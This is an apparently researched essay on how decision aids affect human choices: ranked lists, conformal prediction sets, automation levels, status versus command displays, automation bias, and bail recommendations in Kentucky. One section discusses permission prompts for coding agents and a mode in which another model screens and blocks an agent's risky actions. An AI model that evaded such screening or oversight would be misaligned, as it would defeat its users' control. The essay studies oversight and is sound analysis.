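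The best design for a list of diagnoses depends on why position affects a doctor's choice. Alphabetical order would stop her from taking rank as a sign of quality, but one diagnosis would still come first. A shorter list would make her more likely to read every diagnosis.

### Diagnoses, job candidates and side-by-side answers

It is unclear how large these effects are for ranked diagnoses. A searcher who opens a useless page can return to the list in seconds, but a doctor who treats the wrong disease may not find out for days. The doctor therefore has more reason to read the whole list. She may also recognise the right diagnosis when she sees it, much as people recognised the website they wanted. Neither helps if the right diagnosis is missing from the list, because then she has to think of it herself.

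Researchers can measure how a job candidate's position in a ranked list affects a recruiter's decision by moving the same application up or down the list. If the application leads to an interview 40% of the time from first place and 25% of the time from fifth, the change in position accounts for 15 percentage points. But employers never learn how the candidates they rejected would have performed, so researchers can't tell whether the recruiter followed the ranking too much or too little.

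A user comparing two model answers side by side can easily read both, so position might matter less. *PerSo* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, asked models and people to choose between two persuaders. The order was random for the models, and 12 of the 15 chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time. The other three favoured the second option, choosing it in 60% to 65.5% of cases. The people's answers are harder to interpret because the right answer was second in most of the examples they saw. As the paper acknowledges, someone who often chose the second option could have been right.

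*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) has the same problem in a set of difficult multiple-choice questions where the right answer was always option 1. People chose option 1 for 38.2% of these questions, compared with 20.9% in other question sets with random ordering. The paper treats the difference as a sign of position bias, but everyone who chose option 1 was also choosing the right answer, so people may just have known some of the answers.

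The 20.9% figure is more informative because people with no position bias would choose the first of four randomly ordered options about 25% of the time. The observed rate was slightly lower, so the strong preference for top search results evidently doesn't extend to every short list.

### How prediction sets work

A top-k list always contains the model's k likeliest labels, such as the top ten. A prediction set varies in length. It contains every label that the model can't rule out at a stated error rate, so an easy case may produce one label and a hard case several. The requirement is:

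probability that the set contains the right label ≥ 1 − error rate

The usual way to build such sets is conformal prediction, and Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe its simplest form. It starts with a model that gives each possible label a probability, and a sample of n cases whose right labels are known. Each case in the sample gets a score:

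score = 1 − probability the model gave to the right label

The developers sort these scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − error rate), rounded up, as the cut-off. For a new case, the set includes every label whose score, 1 minus its probability, is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose a hospital has 19 past patients with known diagnoses and accepts a 10% error rate. Since 20 × 0.9 = 18, the cut-off is the 18th lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. Three new patients might then get these results:

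| Patient | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Lung clot | Bronchitis | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% | 3% | 2% | Pneumonia |
| B | 55% | 30% | 10% | 5% | Pneumonia, heart failure |
| C | 34% | 28% | 22% | 16% | All four |

A single-answer display would show the same diagnosis for all three patients. The sets show that the model has narrowed the possibilities for patient A but ruled out nothing for patient C.

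The error rate is an average over all cases, and it depends on new patients resembling those in the sample. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) warns that it doesn't apply to single-label sets on their own. Suppose 60 of 100 patients get a single-label set and eight of those labels are wrong, while two of the 40 larger sets omit the right diagnosis. The overall error rate is 10%, as intended, but the single labels are wrong 13% of the time, so a doctor would be mistaken to read one as "90% certain."

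A set of possible answers can include the right one when the top answer is wrong. When *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) tested models on cancer classification, the set contained the right label in 79.7% of the cases where the top label was wrong. For one breast cancer patient, the set included subtypes with different levels of HER2, a protein that affects treatment, and this difference showed that she needed further tests. No doctors used the sets in this evaluation, so it doesn't measure how often a doctor would have chosen the right label.

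*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that there is still no clear account of how a person should use a prediction set. The set for patient B doesn't show that the model assigns pneumonia almost twice the probability of heart failure. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) treats the question mathematically, as finding the action that minimises expected loss for someone who knows only the set and its error rate. For patient B, that action might be another test instead of treatment for either disease.

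### Single answers, lists and sets compared

Cresswell and colleagues tested whether conformal sets help people more than lists of a fixed length do. Online participants identified objects photographed from awkward angles, emotions in Reddit comments, or the type of thing a name referred to. They saw either no suggestions, the model's three most likely labels, or a conformal set. The researchers matched the lists and sets so that both contained the right label about equally often. They told participants how often that was, but did not indicate which label the model ranked as most likely.

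Cresswell and colleagues found that people were more accurate with the sets than with the top-3 lists in all three tasks. The model's ranking was hidden, so people could not have gained this advantage by following its first choice. The sets were shorter on average, at 1.7 to 2.5 labels, and their length showed how uncertain the model was. But no group was given a single suggested label, so the experiment can't show whether a set is better than one label.

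In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Participants saw no prediction, a single answer, a top-10 list or a prediction set. The list and the set both ran from most to least likely, and the researchers didn't vary this order. The single answer and the list came with the model's confidence, but the set did not.

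The researchers had degraded three quarters of the images, for example with blur or artificial snow. The table shows average accuracy, and its two lower rows cover degraded images that were hard for the model.

| Images | No prediction | Single answer | Top-10 list | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Hard, with sets averaging 30 labels | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
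| Hard, with sets averaging 91 labels | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

Across all images, the three displays were almost equally useful. But in the bottom row, people with a top-10 list did far worse than people with no prediction. The list contained the right label for only two of the ten images in that group, and the single answer was right for only one. A list that usually omitted the right answer seems to have misled people more than a single answer that was usually wrong.

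One reason may be that a wrong answer was easier to recognise when it was shown alone. Among participants who saw a single answer, 60% reported using the map of related labels to look for a better match, compared with 23% to 28% of those who saw a list or set. People who see ten plausible labels may assume that the right one is among them.

People also often missed the right label when it was displayed. The sets for the hard degraded images contained it 90% of the time, but people using them were right only 45% to 51% of the time. On easy degraded images, every display contained the right label, but each additional label gave people another chance to choose wrongly. Accuracy was 90% with a single answer, 86% with a list and 80% with a set.

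Set length mattered most for hard images that had not been degraded. Accuracy was 74% when sets averaged eight labels and 53% when they averaged about 51. The longer sets were for different and probably harder images, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of length alone.

### Whether several options weaken a default

Offering several options seems to reduce the influence of any single answer, but it can make people more likely to choose from the options shown. On undegraded images, 39% of Zhang and colleagues' participants with a single answer accepted it every time. With a top-10 list, 95% chose all their answers from the list, and with a set, 90% did. For degraded images, the figures were 3%, 25% and 48%. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since a longer list is more likely to include whatever a person would have chosen anyway. But participants did poorly when the right label was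 missing, which suggests that they also searched less outside the list.

Some systems don't let people choose an answer outside the set. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez in which this restriction tended to make decisions more accurate when the model was well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities matched how often it was right. The restriction also prevents people from choosing the right answer when the set omits it.

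It is harder to tell from these experiments whether the first item becomes the new default. In Zhang and colleagues' exit survey, 13 of the 26 participants who said they trusted the prediction sets also said they focused on the top suggestions, but this is a small number of people describing their own behaviour. A direct test would show participants the same set in different orders, as the search experiments did.

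Hiding the model's ranking should reduce any pull towards its first choice, but it could harm users who need the ranking. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes two imaginary users. One recognises the right label whenever the model's set of labels contains it, and the other picks from the set at random. In Cresswell and colleagues' emotion task, the model's first choice was right 67% of the time, and its top three included the right label 94% of the time. The first user would score 94% with or without the ranking. A user who can't tell the labels apart would score 67% by taking the model's first choice, but only 31% by choosing at random from an unranked list. Hiding the ranking would help a user who can recognise the right label but would otherwise stop at the model's first choice.

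## Advice, commands and actions that go ahead unless stopped

Some software gives a doctor a ranked list of diagnoses to choose from. Other software proposes a single action, carries it out once someone approves, or carries it out unless someone objects in time. Engineers have compared these arrangements since the 1970s, often in aviation, where pilots share control with automated systems.

### Levels of automation

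Sheridan and Verplank ranked these possibilities on a ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). The table paraphrases a version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, and combines its last three levels.

| Level | What the software does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Nothing happens |
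| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The action has already happened |
| 8–10 | Acts, and informs the person only on request, at its own discretion or not at all | The action has already happened |

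Software that gives a bail judge a recommendation is at level 4. It would be at level 5 if it drafted the release order and issued it as soon as the judge clicked "approve", and at level 6 if it issued the order at five o'clock unless she cancelled it.

Level 6 is a default in the strictest sense, because the output takes effect if nobody does anything. The pre-filled risk form is closer to level 5, because the officer still has to submit it. People may treat a level 4 suggestion as a default by returning to it when they can't find anything better, although it isn't formally one.

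The scale ranks systems by how much they do without a person. How strongly a system puts forward an output also depends on when it makes a suggestion and how it words it, and two systems at level 4 can differ in both. The scale also has no obvious place for a prediction such as "40% risk", which proposes no action. Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this by rating the analysis of information separately from the choice of an action.

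Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, notes that full automation is often best for rigid tasks where the system is unlikely to fail. Choosing a level of automation is harder in changing environments, where the designer can't foresee every situation.

### Consent and exception

Aviation researchers call level 5 management by consent, because the system acts only with a person's approval. Under management by exception, the system acts unless a person intervenes, as at level 6. Smith, Billings and colleagues (1999) applied the same distinction to relationships between organisations, specifically between air traffic managers and airlines, in *Alternative Architectures for Distributed Cooperative Problem-Solving in the National Airspace System*.

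Suppose a court's software prepares 100 release orders a day, five of them wrong, and an officer has time to check 60. She catches every error in the orders she checks, so on average two wrong orders remain among the other 40. Under management by consent, those 40 orders wait until the next day, so no wrong order goes out, but 38 people stay in jail longer than they should. Under management by exception, all 40 go out, including the two wrong ones.

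Exception therefore suits tasks where delay does more harm than an occasional wrong action, and consent suits actions that are hard to undo. But consent only protects people if the officer leaves orders waiting until she has checked them. If she approves the last 40 without reading them so she can go home, the two wrong orders go out, just as they would under exception, and the records show that she approved them.

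### A poor route suggested to airline pilots

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested three versions of a program for rerouting aircraft around bad weather. They randomly assigned 30 airline pilots, ten to each version. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying experience.

In the sketching version, pilots built a route by clicking points on a map, and the program calculated the route's fuel use and arrival time. In the request version, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the program for the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had both tools and also displayed a suggested route as soon as the case opened. The researchers told these pilots that they could accept the suggestion, keep the original route or develop their own.

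Each pilot worked through the same four cases. The table shows how many chose the program's exact route in cases 1 and 3, and how many chose to pass the storm on the same side as the program's route in cases 2 and 4.

| Case | Quality of the program's route | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acceptable | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | Best available | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
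| 3 | Poor | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 4 | A matter of judgment | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The program helped in case 2, where four of the sketching pilots flew south of the storm into headwinds. Their routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the four had never looked at the wind map.

In case 3, the program proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms because it treated the weather forecast as certain, though a pilot should have known that the storms could grow together. Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version still chose this route, compared with one of the ten who sketched their own routes. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, describes this as a fourfold difference, but it amounts to only three pilots. Layton and colleagues give no significance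 test for it, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p = 0.30.

Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out routes on both sides of the storms in case 3, more than in either other group, so they weren't accepting the program's suggestion blindly. Several drew a western route but rejected it only because they found moderate turbulence on the last third. They then went back to the program's route without examining its risks as closely. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

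Case 1 suggests that drawing a route made pilots more careful because they had to zoom in to choose each leg. At one point they could see how close the direct path came to the storm, and six of them chose a route further away in case the forecast was wrong. Most pilots in the other groups looked at the program's finished route on the national map, where the gap seemed adequate. The program gave everyone the same weather data, but its design affected which data they examined closely.

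Layton and colleagues therefore consider "over-reliance" too shallow an explanation. Alberdi (2009) makes a similar objection in a review of errors with computer aids. Calling an error "over-reliance" makes more training or stricter procedures seem the natural remedy, but these don't address every cause. In case 3, a pilot told to trust the program less might still have rejected the western route for its turbulence. Layton and colleagues suggest showing the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots have to compare them, but warn that pilots might then overlook a better route the program had missed.

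In *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, the team repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) concludes from both groups' results that an early suggestion can change how people assess a situation as well as which plan they choose. Showing a court officer the model's output before she has read the file raises a similar concern.

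### Describing the ice or commanding a response

Ice on an aircraft is a hard test for a decision aid because pilots have little time and can't easily check whether the aid is right. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey in which 93% of 386 regional airline pilots said they mainly detected ice by looking for it. But pilots can't see the tail from the cockpit, and at night they may see very little of the wings.

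Bragg and colleagues describe two kinds of display for this problem. A status display gives the crew information about the ice and leaves them to decide how to respond. A command display recommends what to do, so the crew doesn't have to work out a response from the diagnosis. In the terms used for bail, the status display is closer to a prediction and the command display is closer to a recommendation.

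Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared status and command displays in a flight simulator. They gave nine pilots a status display, nine a command display and nine no aid. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in icing conditions, and the displays were accurate on some and inaccurate on others.

Pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots with no aid when the information was accurate, and worse when it was inaccurate. The harm from inaccurate information was particularly large with command displays and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

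A wrong command may do more harm than a wrong status report because it removes an opportunity to notice the error. Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail, for example, can require nearly opposite responses. A pilot lowers the nose to recover from a stall of the wings but raises it to recover from a stall of the tailplane. If a display wrongly shows ice on the tail, she still has to think about what that would mean, and may realise that the aircraft isn't behaving that way. If the display shows only a command to pull up, she may do so before thinking about the cause.

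Whether commands must be perfectly reliable depends on how much they help when they are right. If an accurate command is no better than an accurate status display, the status display is safer whenever errors are possible. But if, compared with the status display, a right command prevented four more stalls per 100 approaches and a wrong one caused 20 more, the command display would be better overall as long as it was right more than 83% of the time.

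### Missing what the aid misses

People who rely on an aid make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it. They can also make a commission error, which is following wrong advice without checking other evidence or despite evidence against it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment.

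Eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges. They had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the map and gauges were always right.

The aid gave correct instructions for 88 of the 100 events, no instructions for six and wrong instructions for six. The table shows the average number of events that participants handled correctly, with some figures calculated from the report's other averages.

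| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with correct instructions | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 where the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with wrong instructions | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

People without the aid almost never missed the six events that the aid did not flag, while people with it missed an average of 2.4. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six, although they could have checked each instruction against instruments they knew were accurate.

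Participants with the aid still did better overall, because correct instructions were much more common than wrong ones. The published abstract states that people without the aid outperformed those with it, but this is true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the experiment as grounds for alarm about cockpit design, though the totals in the NASA report suggest a more mixed conclusion.

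Each correct instruction raised the chance of a right response by about 13 percentage points, and each failure lowered it by about 52. If people had kept responding this way, the aid would have increased the total number of right responses at any accuracy above about 80%. Its actual accuracy was 88%. This calculation treats every event as equally important, which would be a mistake if the aid failed mainly in emergencies.

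On average, the participants underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, which shows that stated trust can be a poor predictor of reliance.

An omission error can be understood as the result of an unseen default. When an aid normally announces every problem, its silence amounts to a default report that nothing is wrong, and the user accepts that report by doing nothing. Rewording the aid's instructions as descriptions wouldn't prevent these errors, because the aid gives no message when they occur.

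Skitka then tested several remedies with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Neither a partner nor the word "verify" beside every instruction reduced errors. Telling people they must check each instruction had no significant effect either. Training that explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them reduced commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but didn't reduce omission errors. The partners also had arithmetic problems to solve, so a second person with nothing else to do might have helped more.

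Professional pilots can make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of computerised aircraft in flight scenarios that allowed both kinds of error. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An organisation that relies on users' own accounts of how they checked an output could therefore be misled.

### Do stronger proposals have stronger effects?

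Researchers often conclude from this work that a stronger proposal helps more when it is right and harms more when it is wrong. The experiments provide good evidence that an aid can both help and harm. They provide much less evidence about the effect of the proposal's strength, because most of the comparisons are between having an aid and not having one.

The students in Skitka's experiment received either instructions or nothing, so they might have made just as many omission errors with an aid that announced events without telling them what to do. The flight-planning experiment did vary the strength of the output, since one group had to ask for a route and another received one automatically. But the two groups made similar choices in all four cases, and differed by only one pilot in the case with the poor route. The larger differences were between pilots who could get a route from the program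 and pilots who had to draw their own.

The icing experiment is the most direct of the three tests because it compared a display that gave a description with one that gave a command. It supports the claim that commands do more harm than descriptions when they are wrong, though it had only nine pilots in each group. It is weaker evidence that commands help more when they are right, since both displays helped when they were accurate.

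Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians and 516 members of the public to read summaries of calls about mental health crises and decide whether to send medical help or the police. Some participants received no advice, and others received advice from a biased or an unbiased AI system. The biased system's advice favoured sending the police more often when the person in crisis was African American or Muslim.

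The advice was also either prescriptive or descriptive. Prescriptive advice told participants which kind of help to call. Descriptive advice only flagged a risk of violence in some calls, and left participants to decide what to do.

Without advice, participants' decisions showed no bias. With prescriptive advice from the biased system, both clinicians and members of the public chose the police more often for African American and Muslim men. Participants who saw the biased system's flags made decisions about as unbiased as those made without advice.

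This is good evidence that wording can limit the harm from a biased system, but not that flags preserve the benefits of a good one. People may have noticed the flags and judged them sensibly, or they may have largely ignored them, in which case they would also ignore useful warnings. The two forms also differed in content. "Call the police" names an action, while a risk of violence is one reason to take it. Someone could agree that there is a risk and still send a doctor.

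### Permission prompts in coding agents

Since 2025, many programmers have had to approve actions proposed by coding agents throughout the working day. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It typically pauses for permission before an action that could do damage, such as deleting a folder. This is management by consent, level 5 of the scale.

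Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. The company interpreted this as a sign of fatigue and introduced a mode in which another model screens the agent's actions and blocks those that seem dangerous.

The 93% approval rate is a match rate, so it doesn't show whether users rejected the right requests. If 70 of every 1,000 requests were harmful or unwanted, a user could reach 93% by rejecting exactly those 70, or by rejecting 70 at random and letting through about 65 of the bad ones. Some people have probably stopped reading the prompts, but the approval rate alone doesn't show that.

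The approval rate also depends on which requests reach the user. Programmers can tell Claude Code to stop asking about actions they consider safe, which removes easy approvals from the count. A better agent would make fewer bad requests, so its approval rate should rise even if its users read every prompt carefully. A programmer may also reject a harmless command because she has changed her mind about the task.

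Researchers could measure over-reliance by planting unsafe requests in a test environment, much as Skitka planted wrong instructions, and comparing how often users approve unsafe and safe requests. Response time would be weaker evidence, since an experienced programmer can recognise a safe command in a second.

Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), suggests that users move from consent towards exception as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. They may have been watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong, instead of approving each step. The interruption rates don't measure how many harmful actions users missed, and some actions finish before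 anyone can stop them.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to disregard or override its output and to "remain aware" of automation bias. The article sets no maximum acceptance rate and does not prohibit pre-filled answers.

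Skitka's results suggest that awareness helps but is not enough, since training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. In most cases, it requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks might work better than the shared checks in Skitka's experiment, where pairs watched the same screen together.

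The duties in Article 14 were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before then. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

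## What overriding costs: effort, reasons and blame

The AI Act requires that people be able to override a high-risk system, but doing so can still take effort and expose them to blame. A court officer who rejects the model's 40% estimate has to work out another number and may have to give a reason for it. If she lowers the estimate and the defendant then disappears, her colleagues may ask why she ignored the software.

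The effort of overriding, the need to give a reason and the risk of blame should mainly discourage overrides that people care little about. Having to type a reason may stop someone from raising a defendant's predicted risk from 40% to 50% on a hunch, but probably not if they know that the defendant has bought a one-way plane ticket.

### Requests and reasons

A statistical program can forecast next month's sales from past sales, but it doesn't account for a promotion the company is about to run, so a manager may need to adjust the forecast. Goodwin (2000) notes in *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* that people in earlier research did this badly, changing reliable forecasts unnecessarily and ignoring forecasts that would have been an ideal starting point for an adjustment.

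Goodwin tested three remedies in an experiment. In one version, the statistical forecast was the default and participants had to explicitly request a change. In another, they had to record a reason for changing it. In the third, they entered an adjustment to the forecast, such as "add 20", instead of a revised figure. Requiring a request or a reason led people to make better use of the forecasts and improved accuracy. Asking for an adjustment was less successful.

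The two successful methods probably worked by making it harder to change the forecast than to keep it. Typing "add 20" takes no more effort than typing "120", and a box for adjustments may even suggest that the forecast needs adjusting. Requiring a reason could also help people realise when they don't have one. If so, the requirement would stop helping once people learned to type the same phrase every time.

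Requiring extra effort to override a prediction does not always help. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, having to type a corrected figure barely improved accuracy. More than half of the suggestions were wrong, so discouraging people from rejecting them could do little good. Goodwin's remedies were meant for forecasts that people changed too often.

Business forecasters seem to adjust statistical forecasts too often. Fildes and Goodwin, in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, report excessive adjustment in four companies. According to the OTexts textbook chapter *Judgmental adjustments*, large adjustments seem to be the most accurate, while small ones, especially upward, tend to reduce accuracy. Making adjustments slightly more burdensome would suit this problem, because it would discourage small changes but leave large ones worth making.

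The chapter and *Against your better judgment?*, which surveyed 149 forecasters, both recommend that forecasters document and justify their adjustments. *Against your better judgment?* also recommends that organisations assess the results of their overrides. A company can do this fairly easily because it learns its actual sales every month, but a court can't do the same when it keeps a defendant in jail, since it never learns whether he would have come back for his hearing.

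### The freedom to adjust a model

Making a model's output harder to change could backfire if people can refuse to use the model. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) reported that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a different task in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*.

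In one study, 280 online participants predicted how many bikes people would rent in a given hour, based on the weather, the time and the type of day. Average demand was 190 bikes, and participants learned that the model's predictions were off by 80 on average. Some participants had to choose once, before making 20 predictions, whether to use the model's predictions unchanged or work without seeing them. Others had the same choice but could adjust each of the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes. The rest saw every model prediction and could change it freely, so they did not have to choose.

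| What participants could do | Chose to use the model | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Use the predictions unchanged, or not at all | 51.1% (47 of 92) | 128 bikes |
| Change each prediction by up to 50, or not use them | 73.9% (65 of 88) | 110 bikes |
| See the predictions and change them freely | – | 100 bikes |

Being allowed to adjust the model's predictions made participants more likely to use the model, and those who could adjust them were more accurate. The limit of 50 bikes made no clear difference, since the two groups that could adjust did not differ significantly in accuracy. Half of the participants also saw charts of how each factor affected the predictions. They chose the model 63.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those without the charts, a difference that could be due to chance.

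The gain in accuracy seems to come mostly from more people using the model. If the model's error on these 20 cases was close to 80, people in the first group who worked without it must have had an average error of nearly 180, since the group as a whole averaged 128. If people in the second group who worked without the model did equally badly, those who used and adjusted its predictions had an average error of about 85. Their predictions would then have been slightly worse on average than the model's, but still far better than those made without it.

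This result is compatible with Goodwin's. His participants faced a small burden when changing forecasts but could still change every one, whereas some of Bohlen and colleagues' participants had no control once they accepted the model. A court can require its officers to open the software but can't easily make them take it seriously. Officers who find overriding too burdensome might start ignoring the model, as the caseworkers did in the employment trial that Liu and colleagues describe.

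### How experience changes acceptance

People also learn from what happens when they accept a default. Roth, Waldman and Erev studied this in *The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults* (2024). Their 180 participants each played a game of 100 rounds. In each round, they chose between two buttons, one labelled "recommended default for most users". The buttons swapped sides at random, so only the label distinguished them. After every choice, participants saw how many points each button would have given.

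For some participants, the default always gave 0.1 points more than the other button. For the rest, the other button gave one point more than the default in 90% of rounds and ten points less in the remaining 10%, so the default was again better by 0.1 points on average.

At the start, participants accepted the default 73% of the time. Over all 100 rounds, they accepted it 88% of the time when it was always better, but 36% of the time when it protected them from a rare loss. Guessing would have led them to pick the default half the time, so people with the protective default chose the better button less often than chance.

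Roth and colleagues then ran the game with 165 new participants and pre-selected the default. Initial acceptance was 90%, but with the protective default it fell to 38% by the third round. The averages over all rounds were 89% and 33%, almost the same as before. Pre-selection seems to have affected people's first few choices and very little after that, although this compares separate experiments. Participants also had to wait two seconds before they could continue, so keeping the default did not save them much time. In real software, where keeping a default is faster, the effect of pre-selection might last longer.

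The researchers propose that people base each choice on a few past experiences. If a participant remembers five random rounds, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of them included the rare loss, which makes the default look like the worse choice. The default looks better if she remembers at least one loss, so she would accept it about 41% of the time, which is close to what people did.

Many model outputs protect people against rare harms in the same way. Suppose software recommends another test for certain patients, and one test in ten finds something serious. A doctor who thinks back over her last five such patients will often remember only tests that found nothing, and may start to override a recommendation that is worth following. The game isn't enough to establish that doctors behave like this, because it involved no predictions and gave participants complete feedback after every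 choice.

Judges get much less feedback, and it is one-sided. A judge may read in the newspaper that someone she released committed a crime, but nobody finds out if she jails someone who would have caused no trouble. She could therefore conclude from experience that leniency is dangerous, even if most of her lenient decisions turn out well.

### Kentucky's recommendation against money bail

The best evidence on whether blame affects overriding comes from Kentucky, where judges could see a model's predictions before the state attached recommendations to them. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this change to separate the effect of the recommendations from that of the underlying predictions.

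Kentucky's model was a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions about the defendant and the charge. A court employee called a pretrial officer added up the points, which could range from 0 to 24. Scores of 0 to 5 were low risk, 6 to 13 were moderate and 14 or more were high. A defendant with another case pending (seven points), a past misdemeanour conviction (two), a past missed court date (two) and a history of drug or alcohol abuse (two) would have scored 13, a moderate risk. A past felony conviction would have added one point and made him a high risk.

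Within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival at the jail, the officer phoned a judge and described the case. The officer could mention the risk level but did not give the underlying score. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to put up money to be released.

A law that took effect on 8 June 2011 recommended release without money bail, which Albright calls "lenient bail", for defendants with low or moderate risk. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how officers calculated the scores. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

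The new default was much more lenient than the judges had been. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but before the law, judges had set lenient bail in only 32% of all cases. The state made a policy decision when it chose to recommend lenient bail for scores below 14, since a cutoff of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing.

### Information or blame

Albright compares two theories of why a recommendation might change a judge's decision. According to the first, the recommendation only gives the judge information about the defendant's risk. Kentucky's judges already had the risk levels, so under this theory the recommendation should have had no effect.

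According to the second theory, the recommendation changes how much blame a judge bears for a mistake. If she sets lenient bail and the defendant misses court or commits a crime, people may blame her. If the state recommended lenient bail, she can share that blame with the legislature. Lenient bail should then become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants but not for high-risk ones.

In Albright's model, the judge compares two expected costs:

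cost of lenient bail = chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct

cost of money bail = chance that the defendant stays in jail × cost of jailing him

Suppose a defendant has a 30% chance of misconduct if released and a 50% chance of staying in jail if he has to pay. The judge gives blame for misconduct a weight of 10 and jailing him a weight of 4. The expected downside is then 3 for lenient bail and 2 for money bail, so she sets money bail. If a recommendation reduces the weight of blame from 10 to 6, the downside of lenient bail falls to 1.8 and she releases him without payment, even though her estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

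In the model, Albright assumes that judges face no blame for misconduct by someone on money bail, because the judge appears to have been right to be strict. One of Albright's anecdotes about blame comes from Milwaukee, where a district attorney faced calls for his removal after a defendant released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Part of the criticism was that the bail did not fit the defendant's risk assessment. Officials can therefore face less blame for a bad outcome if they followed the recommendation than if they overrode it.

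### Comparing cases before and after the law

Albright analysed more than 130,000 bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. The law also told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright left out those offences so that a change in who was arrested would not look like a change in judges' decisions.

The first comparison, a difference-in-differences design, uses high-risk defendants as a control group because they never received a recommendation. In June 2011, lenient bail rose sharply for low- and moderate-risk defendants but showed no similar rise for high-risk ones, which is evidence against a general shift toward leniency. The estimated effect was an increase of 15 or 16 percentage points (the paper gives both figures) from 31%, or about half.

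The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13. For defendants with a score of 0, lenient bail rose by 14.8 percentage points from a base of 60%, and for those with a score of 13 it rose by 10.1 points from a base of 18%. The data cover less than three months before the law, because the state had changed its scoring method that March, which leaves little time to check whether the two groups already had different trends.

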